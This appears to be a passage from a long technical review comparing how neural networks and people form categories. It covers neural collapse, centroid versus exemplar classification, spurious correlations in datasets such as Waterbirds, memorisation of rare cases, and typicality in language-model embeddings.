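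A fully collapsed classifier stores prototypes, because its last layer holds a scaled copy of each class's average. Its embeddings also lose everything that distinguishes training images of the same class. With 1,000 equally common classes, a label takes about 10 bits, and a fully collapsed embedding would carry no more information than that about a training image. Papyan and colleagues used Shannon's theory to explain why the class averages are evenly spaced. If each average is treated as a message sent with a little noise, even spacing gives the fewest errors.

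Accuracy on new images rose during the late phase of training in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. But on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes and the hardest of the seven datasets, it fell for two of the three networks, in one case from 65.0 to 62.4 per cent. Collapse increased as training continued, so the gains could come from some other effect of training longer.

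Collapse mainly concerns the images a network trained on. AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022) reported that it also occurs on new images, but much more slowly.

Many modern models never reach this state. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, point out that developers often stop training early or train without labels, and that both leave a lot of variation within classes. Much of the shrinking happens late in training, so models that stop early miss it. Without labels, nothing in training pushes all photographs of leopards onto one point. A language model can't reach zero error, because different words can follow the same text.

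### When the average of a few examples is enough

If a class hasn't collapsed, a few examples may give a poor estimate of its centroid. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, worked out when the estimate is good enough. They froze the weights of ResNet50, an image classifier trained on 1,000 kinds of thing, and showed it photographs of 1,000 other kinds, such as coatis and numbats. For each pair of kinds, they averaged the embeddings of a few photographs of each, then assigned each new photograph to the kind with the nearer average.

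Accuracy was 98.6 per cent with five photographs of each kind and 92.0 per cent with one. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and averaging the raw pixels of five photographs gave 66 per cent. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore comes from the embedding, which the network learned from other categories.

Their formula predicts the accuracy on new members of class a when the alternative is class b and there are m examples of each. Its main terms are

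SNR = ½ × (S + B/m) / √(1/(D × m) + V(b)/m + V(a)),

where SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. The chance of an error is the chance that a number from a standard bell curve exceeds it. The terms describe the shape of the two classes:

- S is the squared distance between the two true centroids, divided by the average squared distance of class a's members from their own centroid.
- B compares the two classes' spreads. It is negative when class a is more spread out than class b.
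- D is the effective number of dimensions in which class a varies. A class that varies equally in 40 directions has a D of 40. If 97 per cent of its variation is in one direction and 1 per cent in each of three others, D is only about 1.06.
- V(a) and V(b) measure how much each class varies along the line between the two centroids.

Suppose that S is 0.5, that B is 0 and that V is 0.01 for both classes. The formula then gives these accuracies:

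| Examples of each class | 10 dimensions | 40 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 88% |
| 5 | 92% | 97% |
| Unlimited | 99% | 99% |

Extra dimensions help because every example is unusual in some way. If a class varies in only a few directions, a new coati's peculiarities will often match or oppose those of the one coati in memory, which distorts the distance between them. In many dimensions, the peculiarities of two coatis are nearly always at right angles, so the distances vary much less. Averaging more examples also reduces this kind of error.

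More examples can't remove the effect of V(a), because the formula doesn't divide it by m. If coatis vary in the direction of numbats, some coatis will be nearer to the numbat centroid than to their own, even when both centroids are exactly right. A classifier that also took into account how each class varies could avoid some of these errors.

Unequal spread causes lopsided errors when examples are few. For two flowers, the prairie gentian and the plumbago, the method correctly identified 87 per cent of the gentians but only 44 per cent of the plumbagos, which is worse than guessing.

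Sorscher and colleagues also compared averages with a rule that stores every example and copies the label of the nearest one. This rule did better only with more than roughly e^(D/10) examples, where D is the number of dimensions, or about 3 examples for 10 dimensions and 150 for 50. This may be why exemplar models have done best in experiments with few features, although copying the nearest example is cruder than Nosofsky's model.

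The method also worked on recordings from 168 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, an area that responds to objects. With five examples, it was right 84 per cent of the time on 64 kinds of artificial image. ResNet50 was right 93 per cent of the time, and AlexNet, an older network, 80 per cent.

Two systems can classify with similar accuracy and still have different embeddings. The classes varied in about 12 effective dimensions in the macaque recordings and about 35 in ResNet50, though the two sets of images were different. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) found a related difference using human brain scans. Some areas of visual cortex supported more accurate classification than others because their class centroids were further apart, whereas in most layers of artificial networks accuracy varied because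 of the number of dimensions. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* extended the theory to a language model, Llama 3 8B, and reported patterns across its layers that are unique to language models.

### Where a centroid classifier goes wrong

Avidan and colleagues studied classes that have many examples but have not collapsed. Their main case was DINOv3 7B, an image model with about 7 billion weights that learned without labels. They computed a centroid for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and assigned each photograph to the class whose centroid direction gave the highest score. They left the photograph being classified out of its own class's centroid. This method was correct for 85.5 per cent of photographs.

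They then split each embedding into its class's centroid and a remainder, the embedding's difference from that centroid. For each class, they applied one random rotation to all the remainders and left the centroid in place. This preserved each embedding's distance from its centroid and from every other embedding in its class. The rotation changed only the directions in which the class varied, and accuracy rose to 100 per cent.

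| Change to the embeddings | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| Each class's variation turned at random | 100% |
| Variation enlarged without limit | 39.2% |
| Variation turned at random, then enlarged without limit | 0.1% |

The rotation left the amount of variation unchanged, so the rise to 100 per cent means that the amount alone doesn't cause the errors. Each embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers, so a random direction is nearly at right angles to every centroid, and after the rotation only about 1/4,096 of a class's variation lies along any one of them. In the real embeddings, about 1.4 per cent lies along the centroid of the class's strongest rival, roughly 60 times as much. For example, a leopard that differs from the average leopard tends to differ in the direction of a jaguar.

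Accuracy also ranged from 62 to 99.6 per cent among 89 classes with nearly the same amount of variation.

Each class had few serious rivals. Comparing a photograph with only its own class and six rivals gave an accuracy within 3 percentage points of that from comparing it with all 1,000 classes. On average, the closest rival for 90 per cent of a class's photographs was one of about 14 classes. The leopard's main rivals included the snow leopard, jaguar and cheetah. Some rivals were things that often appear in the same photographs, such as a plate with a king crab or a stage with a flute.

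Much of the variation also lies along the class's own centroid, which is why the method was still right 39 per cent of the time when the variation far outweighed everything else, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Average accuracy was 87 per cent in the 930 classes where the variation aligned more closely with the class's own centroid than with any other class's, and 60 per cent in the remaining 70.

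The rotation breaks the link with both a class's own centroid and its rivals, so it can't separate their contributions. The evidence that the rivals contribute also includes the comparison of the 930 and 70 classes, and a formula that predicts each class's accuracy from its variation along its own centroid and those of 20 rivals. The predictions correlated with the actual accuracies at 0.95, after the researchers adjusted one number to fit the model as a whole.

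The researchers used each photograph's correct label to choose its rotation, which no classifier could do with an unlabelled photograph, so the 100 per cent accuracy doesn't show that the embeddings contain enough information for perfect classification. They also tested language models, treating 320 common words in children's stories as classes and using centroids to predict the next word. For the language model Qwen3 8B, the rotation raised accuracy from 54 to 100 per cent, although no method could always predict the next word from the text before it.

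The same pattern appeared across 36 models of images, sound and text. Larger models were usually more accurate, but not because their classes were tighter. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, accuracy rose from 41 to 57 per cent while the average spread within classes grew slightly. Less of that spread pointed towards the strongest rival class, and the centroids of rival classes became less alike.

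None of this shows that these models store centroids. The researchers chose the classes and calculated the averages themselves, which is possible for any set of embeddings. A last layer trained on the same embeddings beat the centroids by 3 points for DINOv3 7B and by an average of 12 points for language models that fill in missing words, so the embeddings contain useful information about the classes that the averages leave out.

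### Evidence for stored cases

Language models are *transformers*, a type of network that can learn a category through training, which changes the network's weights, or from examples in the prompt, the text the model receives. Researchers call learning from the prompt *in-context learning*. It affects the model's answers without changing its weights.

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple test to distinguish generalising by rule from generalising by comparing cases. Suppose a learner is shown that a red triangle and a red circle are As and a blue circle is a B, and must then label a blue triangle. Colour alone explains the labels, so a learner who uses the shortest rule will answer B. A learner who compares cases will have equal reason to answer A or B, because the blue triangle differs by one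 feature from both the red triangle and the blue circle.

Small transformers trained on artificial data always followed the rule when they had learned the cases by updating their weights. When the cases were in the prompt, they gave the two labels equally often, as a learner that compares cases would.

However, a language model with 70 billion weights, tested with words for colours and shapes, partly followed the rule when it answered from examples in the prompt. A model with 7 billion weights did so less, and one with 1 billion behaved as if it only compared cases. Chan and colleagues suggested that language contains many simple rules, which large models learn to look for. In support, they showed that a small transformer also followed rules in the prompt after training on problems that required them. They didn't test what the large models had learned in their weights.

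Later, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* that language models also relied on cases when adding. They fine-tuned older models, mainly GPT-2, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they held back sums scattered at random, the models got all of them right. But when they held back a block of 441 neighbouring sums, such as those with both numbers from 40 to 60, accuracy inside the block fell sharply, although more than 95 per cent of all the sums remained for training. A model that had learned the rule for addition would not need to train on neighbouring sums.

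The rules here are very different from those Chan tested, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Chan's transformers needed only to notice that one feature predicted the label, while addition takes several steps. Hu and colleagues also found that models could learn those steps. Models trained to write out the rules and follow them on numbers of up to five digits could add numbers of up to twelve digits with over 95 per cent accuracy.

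Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested Nosofsky's exemplar model against a model that learns rules. They invented adjectives and recorded whether GPT-J, a language model with public training data, was more likely to turn them into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*. They gave the exemplar and rule models the same real words that GPT-J had trained on.

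| Ending of the invented adjective | Agreement with GPT-J: best rule model | Agreement with GPT-J: best exemplar model |
|---|---|---|
| -able | 89% | 89% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 66% | 69% |
| -ous | 66% | 70% |

Words ending in *-able* or *-ish* follow such a regular pattern that both models make the same prediction. Their predictions differ only for words with irregular endings, where the exemplar model did better. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that GPT-J compares new words with stored ones. But the exemplar model's lead is small, and for *-ive* the gap between the two best models could be due to chance.

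Stronger support comes from single words. For the invented adjective *pepulative*, the rule models chose *-ity*, because most real words with similar endings take it. GPT-J chose *-ness*, as did the exemplar model that counted every occurrence of a word. For the similar adjective *manipulative*, the training data contains *manipulativeness* 1,544 times and *manipulativity* 26 times. Across 48,995 real adjectives, GPT-J preferred the form that was more common in its training data about 90 per cent of the time.

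The model also differs from people in counting every occurrence of a word. Hofmann and colleagues report that people generalise from how many different words follow a pattern, so a single very common word sways them less.

In a more recent comparison, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and Chan (2025) gave large models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt. Fine-tuning worked better when the researchers added to the training data conclusions that a model had drawn from the information in its prompt. These results don't support a simple division in which models learn rules through their weights and generalise from individual cases in the prompt.

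*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial languages with known grammars. Fine-tuning did better on new strings like those in training, and the methods did equally well on strings of a different kind. Their biases were similar but became less alike as both learned the language better. Changing the symbols while keeping the grammar affected in-context learning more than fine-tuning, which suggests that in-context learning depended partly on the particular examples.

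*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used a language model's representations of everyday objects to sort them into categories. Comparing each object with category averages was right 92 per cent of the time, and comparing it with stored members 89 per cent. This again favours averages, but it can't settle how a model generalises. As GPT-J's word endings show, embeddings that suit averaging can come from a model that also remembers a great many individual words.

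According to *LECAT* (November 2026), how language models acquire and generalise category knowledge was still underexplored. The paper examines how remembering a category's members, generalising to unseen ones and adjusting to context each depend on the training data. Such work needs models whose training data can be inspected, which is why Hofmann and colleagues chose GPT-J.

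## Why do trained classifiers fail on atypical cases?

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most large models, but researchers can build their own dataset and see what a network learns from it. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset with 4,795 training images. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95 per cent of waterbirds, such as gulls and puffins, appeared over water and 95 per cent of landbirds appeared over forest.

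| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that ignored the birds and followed the rule "water means waterbird" would be right on 4,555 of these images, or 95 per cent, but wrong on all 240 birds against an unusual background. The background is a *spurious correlation*, a feature that goes with a label in the training data but does not determine it. Ordinary photographs contain many such correlations. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, mention that most ImageNet pictures of a tench, a fish, show a fisherman holding it. They also cite networks that learned to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays partly by the metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their scans.

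Sagawa and colleagues treated each cell of the table as a group and used two measures:

average accuracy = Σ share(g) × accuracy(g), over every group g

worst-group accuracy = the lowest accuracy(g) of any group,

where share(g) is the group's share of the training images. The background rule has an average accuracy of 95 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 0. Waterbirds on land are only 1.2 per cent of the images, so a classifier that gets every one of them wrong loses just 1.2 points of average accuracy.

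Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50 on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly, including all the exceptions. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3 per cent and its worst-group accuracy 60.0 per cent. The gap was bigger for a network that classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. Its average accuracy was 94.8 per cent and its worst-group accuracy 41.1 per cent. The network's mistakes resemble those of someone who applies an accurate stereotype to individuals. But Jussim's evidence suggests that people would mostly go by the hair itself, which was visible in the photographs.

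### A preference for simple features

A network may use the background to predict the label even when the bird would also work. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that this happens because training favours whichever useful feature is simplest. For example, a network trained to tell white swans from bears might rely on colour, which works for nearly every picture except those of polar bears, rather than shape, which works for almost all of them but is harder to compute. Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that best separates the classes. A feature is simple if one straight cut is enough, and complex if the classes alternate in bands along it.

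Researchers trained neural networks on 50,000 images that each had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph of a vehicle underneath. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. When the digits were then swapped at random between images, the networks could no longer tell the classes apart, but swapping the vehicles made no difference. On artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it allowed at most 95 per cent accuracy and the complex features allowed 100 per cent.

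Robert Geirhos and colleagues surveyed failures of this kind in 2020 under the name *shortcut learning*. In earlier work, Geirhos's group made pictures in which an object's shape suggested one category and its texture another. People usually classified these pictures by shape, but an ordinary ResNet50 did so only 21 per cent of the time.

A network that uses a shortcut may still have learned the better feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet50 on Waterbirds images and found that its worst-group accuracy was 73.8 per cent when the backgrounds were present and 93.7 per cent when the birds were shown against plain grey. When the training data contained no birds on atypical backgrounds, the figures were 38.4 and 94 per cent.

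They also found that the network's score for an image is roughly the sum of a bird score and a background score. If a gull adds two points for "waterbird" and a forest adds three for "landbird", the network classifies the gull as a landbird. A prototype model adds up evidence from separate features in much the same way and has similar trouble with exceptions.

This network had already trained on ImageNet, so it had a head start in recognising birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. Some of these networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0, yet a new classifier that used their embeddings could still identify what the complex half of the image showed. It did this reliably unless the digits matched the labels in every training image and the other half showed vehicles. The two sets of results are compatible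 because a network's embeddings can contain a feature that the network doesn't use in its answer.

### Learning the exceptions one at a time

A network can classify all 56 waterbirds on land correctly in training and still fail on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues tried three ways of training that show how this happens.

| Training | Worst group, training images | Worst group, new images | Average, new images |
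|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the images | 7.1% | 6.7% | 93.8% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| 300 passes, ordinary settings | 100% | 60.0% | 97.3% |

After one pass through the training data, the network behaves almost as if it followed the background rule. With more training it learns the exceptions, as Smith and Minda's students did, but it does 40 points worse on new exceptions than on the ones it was trained on. A network that had replaced its rule would do about as well on both, so the gap suggests that it memorised many of the exceptions as individual images. The penalty on large weights discourages this memorising, and the network then misclassifies most of the rare group, because those mistakes add little to its average error.

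### When rare classes merge

Imbalance causes a different problem when whole classes are rare. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) analysed it with a simplified network that keeps only the last layer and assumes that the earlier layers can place an image's embedding anywhere within a size limit. If all classes are equally common, the best arrangement is the evenly spaced one found in neural collapse. If some classes are much rarer, separating the common ones reduces the average error more than separating the rare ones. Beyond a certain imbalance, the last layer's weights for the rare classes become identical, which the paper calls *minority collapse*.

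A network trained on thousands of photographs of dogs and cats but only a handful each of coatis and numbats may end up with the same weights for coatis and numbats. Every photograph then gets the same score for both, so the network can only guess between them. Theory predicted this before experiments confirmed it. Identical weights don't explain the errors on the Waterbirds dataset, where waterbirds make up 23 per cent of the images and only some combinations of bird and background are rare.

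### When memorising is the best strategy

Vitaly Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that memorising single cases can be the most accurate way to learn. (He is not the Feldman who studied the length of rules.) Photographs of birds, for example, come in many kinds for each species, such as close-ups, birds in foliage and birds against the sky. A few kinds are common and a great many are rare, which is called a *long tail*. If a learner can't work out the label of one kind from other kinds, but gets the rest of that kind right after one labelled example, then memorising that example makes the learner more accurate.

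For a small case, let half of all photographs belong to 50 kinds that each make up 1 in 100, and the other half to 5,000 kinds that each make up 1 in 10,000. There are two equally likely labels. The learner sees 100 photographs. A kind with frequency α appears exactly once among them with probability 100 × α × (1 − α)⁹⁹, which gives these averages:

| Frequency of the kind | Kinds seen exactly once | Share of new photographs they cover |
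|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18.5 | 18.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49.5 | 0.5% |
| **Total** | **68** | **19%** |

The learner has seen 68 kinds of photograph only once each, and it can't tell which of them are so rare that memorising an example is almost useless. If it memorises all 68 examples, it can correctly label the 19 per cent of new photographs that belong to these kinds. If it memorises none, it has to guess those labels and gets half of them wrong, which raises its error on all new photographs from 33.9 to 43.4 per cent.

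Feldman gives a general formula for the cost of each case that appears once and that the learner gets wrong:

cost = E[α² × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where n is the number of examples and E is the average over all the kinds. The formula gives the expected frequency of a kind that has turned up exactly once. In the small case it is 0.28 percentage points, and 68 such cases add up to the 19 per cent in the table. If every kind had a frequency of 1 in 10,000, the cost would be only 0.01 points per case. Memorising therefore pays only when some kinds have a frequency of around 1/n.

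For a more realistic case, Feldman considered 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples would be the only one of their kind. With ten equally common labels, the lowest possible error is about 15 per cent, and a learner that didn't fit these single examples would have an error about 7 percentage points higher.

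Feldman measures how far a learner has memorised an example by how much more likely it is to label that example correctly when the example is in the training data than when it isn't. He then calculated what happens if this difference can't exceed one half, as might happen with a heavily compressed model. The error rises by about 1.5 percentage points for a group with 5,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, and by about 3.5 for a group with as many kinds but only 10,000 examples. Compressing one model that serves both groups would therefore raise the error more for the smaller group. In later experiments that Feldman cites, Sara Hooker and colleagues found that compression harmed some groups more than others and raised errors most on atypical examples.

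Ignoring the difference between male and female terriers helped a child who had seen few cases only because the two sexes are nearly the same height. But the kinds Feldman describes can have unrelated labels, so knowing the label of one doesn't help to predict the label of another.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory on real image datasets in 2020. The networks had memorised some mislabelled or very odd images and some that were unusual but correctly labelled. Removing these images from training made the networks noticeably less accurate. They also found many pairs of similar, atypical images in which the network classified the test image correctly only if it had trained on the other. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised cases can also help a network with new combinations of rare features.

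*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorising is harmful when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. The theory also fits Waterbirds poorly, because a network that classified images by the bird itself would not need to memorise waterbirds on land.

### Remedies

Showing a network rare groups more often can improve its accuracy on them. When Sagawa and colleagues drew training images equally often from each of the four groups, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 63.7 to 88.0 per cent. The same method failed on a language task, where the network had to judge whether two sentences contradict each other and words such as "never" were a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy on that task fell from 66.4 to 64.8 per cent.

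Their own method, *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), trains the network to reduce the error of whichever group is doing worst. It gives each group a weight, raises that weight when the group's error is high, and scales each example's effect on the network by its group's weight. It raised worst-group accuracy to 91.4 per cent on Waterbirds and 77.7 per cent on the sentences. But it works well only if something stops the network from memorising the training data, because once the network fits every training example, no group has error left to reduce. On hair colour, group DRO with ordinary settings left worst-group accuracy at 41.1 per cent, the same as before, but with a strong penalty on large network weights it reached 86.7 per cent.

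Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a much cheaper remedy, based on their finding that networks often learn the right features anyway. They kept a network's embeddings as they were and retrained only the last layer, on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. They compared it with other methods on Waterbirds:

| Method | Group labels needed | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
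| Standard training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Train twice, with more weight on the first network's errors | For tuning only | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Train on a balanced subset | All training images | 89.1% | – |
| Group DRO | All training images | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Retrain the last layer | A small separate set | 92.9% | 94.2% |

The second method in the table comes from *Just Train Twice* (2021). All the remedies lower the average accuracy shown in the table, but that average weights each group by its share of the training images, which favours classifiers that rely on the background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) uses the plain average over the test images, in which each type of bird appears equally often on land and water. By that measure, retraining the last layer slightly raised accuracy, from 93.6 to 94.3 per cent.

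### Who names the groups?

All these remedies depend on somebody knowing what the shortcut is, since a researcher has to suspect the background before labelling images by it. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that even methods that train without group labels nearly always use some of these labels for tuning. When Roder and Schweighofer tuned by ordinary accuracy instead, group DRO reached only 82.2 per cent on the worst group, though other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

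Group DRO can work well even when the group labels are only approximate. In the hair-colour task, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in the group labels with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant features, such as glasses. Group DRO scored 78.9 per cent on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7 with the right labels and 37.8 for standard training under the same penalty.

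Remedies that reweight the data also need some exceptions in it. When Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 exceptions from the training images, worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4 per cent for standard training, 27.6 for group DRO and 15.1 for retraining the last layer. The embeddings may still have contained information about the bird, but nothing in the training data favoured using it over the background. The researchers created artificial exceptions by marking the bird in 287 images, training a small network to find the birds in the rest, and pasting birds onto the backgrounds of other images. Worst-group accuracy reached about 92 per cent without any natural exceptions, though they still had to know that backgrounds were the problem.

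Some failures can remain after last-layer retraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that a network could improve on its worst group and still be susceptible to spurious correlations. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network's preference for simplicity can harm some groups even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, because those groups are harder to learn.

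### Larger models

The models in these experiments are small by current standards, and larger ones might have seen enough unusual cases to avoid shortcuts. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested this on 194 *vision-language models* in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. These models give pictures and texts embeddings in the same space, so they can classify a picture without further training by finding the description whose embedding is nearest to the picture's.

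In the hardest test, UrbanCars, a classifier must tell city cars, such as sports cars, from country cars, such as pickups. Each picture also has a city or country background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, so there are two shortcuts and eight groups.

| Test | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of training data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 |
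| Hair colour, worst group | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 0.05 | 0.41 |

Bigger models were usually better at ordinary recognition, but not on the worst group in UrbanCars. Three models that scored between 83 and 85 per cent on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31, 74 and 86 per cent. When only model size changed, UrbanCars results rose in 12 cases and fell in 13.

The training data seems to matter more. Models trained on one carefully filtered set of about two billion images averaged 78.7 per cent on the worst group, compared with 54.1 per cent for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the two averages cover different model designs, and some other filtered sets did no better than unfiltered ones. All the models had at most 3.6 billion weights.

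Roder and Schweighofer also tested three large pretrained models on Waterbirds without further training. CLIP, an early vision-language model, classified 31.5 per cent of the worst group correctly, and SAM3, which finds and outlines objects, classified 38.0 per cent correctly. CLIP was right on only 60 per cent of images overall, so it may also have had trouble with the categories themselves. Qwen3-VL, a more recent model that can follow written instructions, scored 70.6 per cent on the worst group when told to ignore the background, and much less without that instruction. On pictures of four dog breeds in unusual settings, CLIP did better than every specially trained classifier in several tests, scoring up to 90 per cent on the worst group. The researchers think this is because photographs of dogs are so common in its training data.

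Telling a model to ignore the background helps only if the user already suspects that the background is affecting its answers. *SPELUNKA* (2026), which proposes a way to search vision-language models for unexpected associations, notes that most earlier methods look for groups on which a model does badly at a defined task. Those methods can't find a shortcut until someone has defined a task and checked the model's answers.

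## Do language models organise concepts as people do?

An image classifier can name most waterbirds correctly from the water around them, so correct labels don't show that a network groups things as people do. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people in more detail in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories, along with people's typicality ratings, from studies by Rosch (1973, 1975) and McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978). They extracted embeddings of these items from more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion weights.

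A language model has several embeddings for each word. The *static* embedding is the list of numbers it looks up before doing any other arithmetic. The *contextual* embeddings come from later layers, after the model has processed the word in a sentence. The researchers always used the sentence "This is a" followed by the item. They could test only open models, because companies that sell closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude don't release these embeddings.

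### Matching human categories

Shani and colleagues first grouped each model's embeddings with *k-means*, a standard clustering method. The method starts with a chosen number of centroids (here, one for each human category), assigns each item to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

To measure how well the clusters matched the categories, they used *adjusted mutual information*, which in its usual form is

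AMI = (I − E) / (H − E).

I is the mutual information between the two groupings, and E is the average mutual information between random groupings with the same group sizes. H is the number of bits needed to identify an item's group, averaged over the two groupings. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

Static embeddings scored about 0.45 on average and the best layer of each model about 0.55. If the 34 categories were equally large and the errors were scattered evenly, a score of 0.55 would mean that nearly a third of the items were in the wrong cluster. The 0.55 is slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same score to choose each model's best layer.

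Bigger models did no better in English. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights that learned by filling in missing words, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed embedding based on the words that appear near it, also scored close to the best layers of recent models. So a learner can recover much of the structure of everyday categories just from which words occur together.

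### Typicality

For the second test, Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's embedding was to that of its category's name. They used the *cosine*, which depends on the directions of the two lists of numbers and not on their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖).

If models organised birds as people do, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The rank correlation between the models' cosine similarities and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models. BERT reached 0.38, but most models trained to predict the next word stayed below 0.15. The layers that separated the categories best matched people's typicality ratings less well than the static embeddings did.

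Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) repeated the test in *Beyond a Bag of Features* and again found little sign of typicality in the embeddings. They also tried a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes each embedding as a short list of features chosen from thousands. Two words count as similar if their lists overlap. The features recovered human categories no better than the embeddings did, and their overlaps were almost unrelated to typicality. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add features to the list for "shovel" without removing any. Adjectives like this also removed features.

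The measures used in both studies may not capture typicality. The embedding of "bird" reflects how writers use that word, which may differ from how they write about robins, and it does not represent the average bird. Rosch's students also answered a question, so the closest equivalent for a model is to ask it the same question.

In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate how typical items were of eight categories, such as fruit and sports, on a scale from 1 to 10, and averaged ten answers for each item. The human data for comparison came from earlier studies in five countries, in which people listed members of each category and the most frequently listed items counted as the most typical.

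| Language | Average correlation between model and people |
|---|---|
| French | 0.74 |
| English | 0.69 |
| German | 0.46 |
| Spanish | 0.44 |
| Portuguese | 0.17 |

The English figure is far above any that Shani and colleagues found, though both the model, GPT-4o-mini, and the human data are different. The Portuguese data came from children and the German data from only 20 people, so those two low figures may reflect the data more than the model. The prompt also explained typicality, using the robin and the penguin as examples, and the model's training data may have included published lists of typical items.

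Other work also finds that the method matters. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites correlations of 0.60 to 0.64 for ratings that ChatGPT gave when asked, and of 0.24 to 0.41 for older models tested on sentences such as "football is a sport".

Their own experiment gave a less favourable result, because models had to produce examples instead of rating them. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and pasta, and gave eight models the same task. The models' lists agreed poorly with people's. Only 82 per cent of the expressions from the best model, which has 70 billion weights, appear at least once in a large collection of Italian web text. Many of the rest were overgeneralisations. For example, after listing a five-armed candelabrum, the model listed one with 13 arms. But the same categories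 were easy or hard for people and models, with food the easiest and plants the hardest.

### Concepts in context

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, the 2025 study that sorted objects by their distance from category averages, used descriptions because single words provide little context. It showed Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, descriptions paired with the right words. It then gave the model a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and took the embedding from which the model predicted the missing word. The model predicted the exact word 80 per cent of the time after one example and 89 per cent after 24.

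These embeddings contained a lot of information about differences within categories. The researchers used them to predict how people rated members of a category on particular features, such as the speed or size of animals. The predictions' correlation with the ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of 52 category-feature pairs, and the median was 0.82. This weakens the claim that models keep only a category's boundary and lose its internal structure, although it isn't a test of typicality.

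The same embeddings were worse at predicting which of three objects people would call the odd one out. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing and a limit of about 68 per cent set by the consistency of people's own choices. The errors were worst when people had judged by colour or texture, which a model trained only on text can't see. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* also notes that models don't necessarily use these embeddings when they write ordinary text.

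*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that, across 128 concepts, language models' representations were more like people's for inanimate things such as furniture and containers than for animals and food.

### Do models compress more than people?

Shani and colleagues' best-known claim is that models compress concepts aggressively while people keep less efficient concepts that preserve more meaning. It rests on a cost similar to the one for remembering eight sizes:

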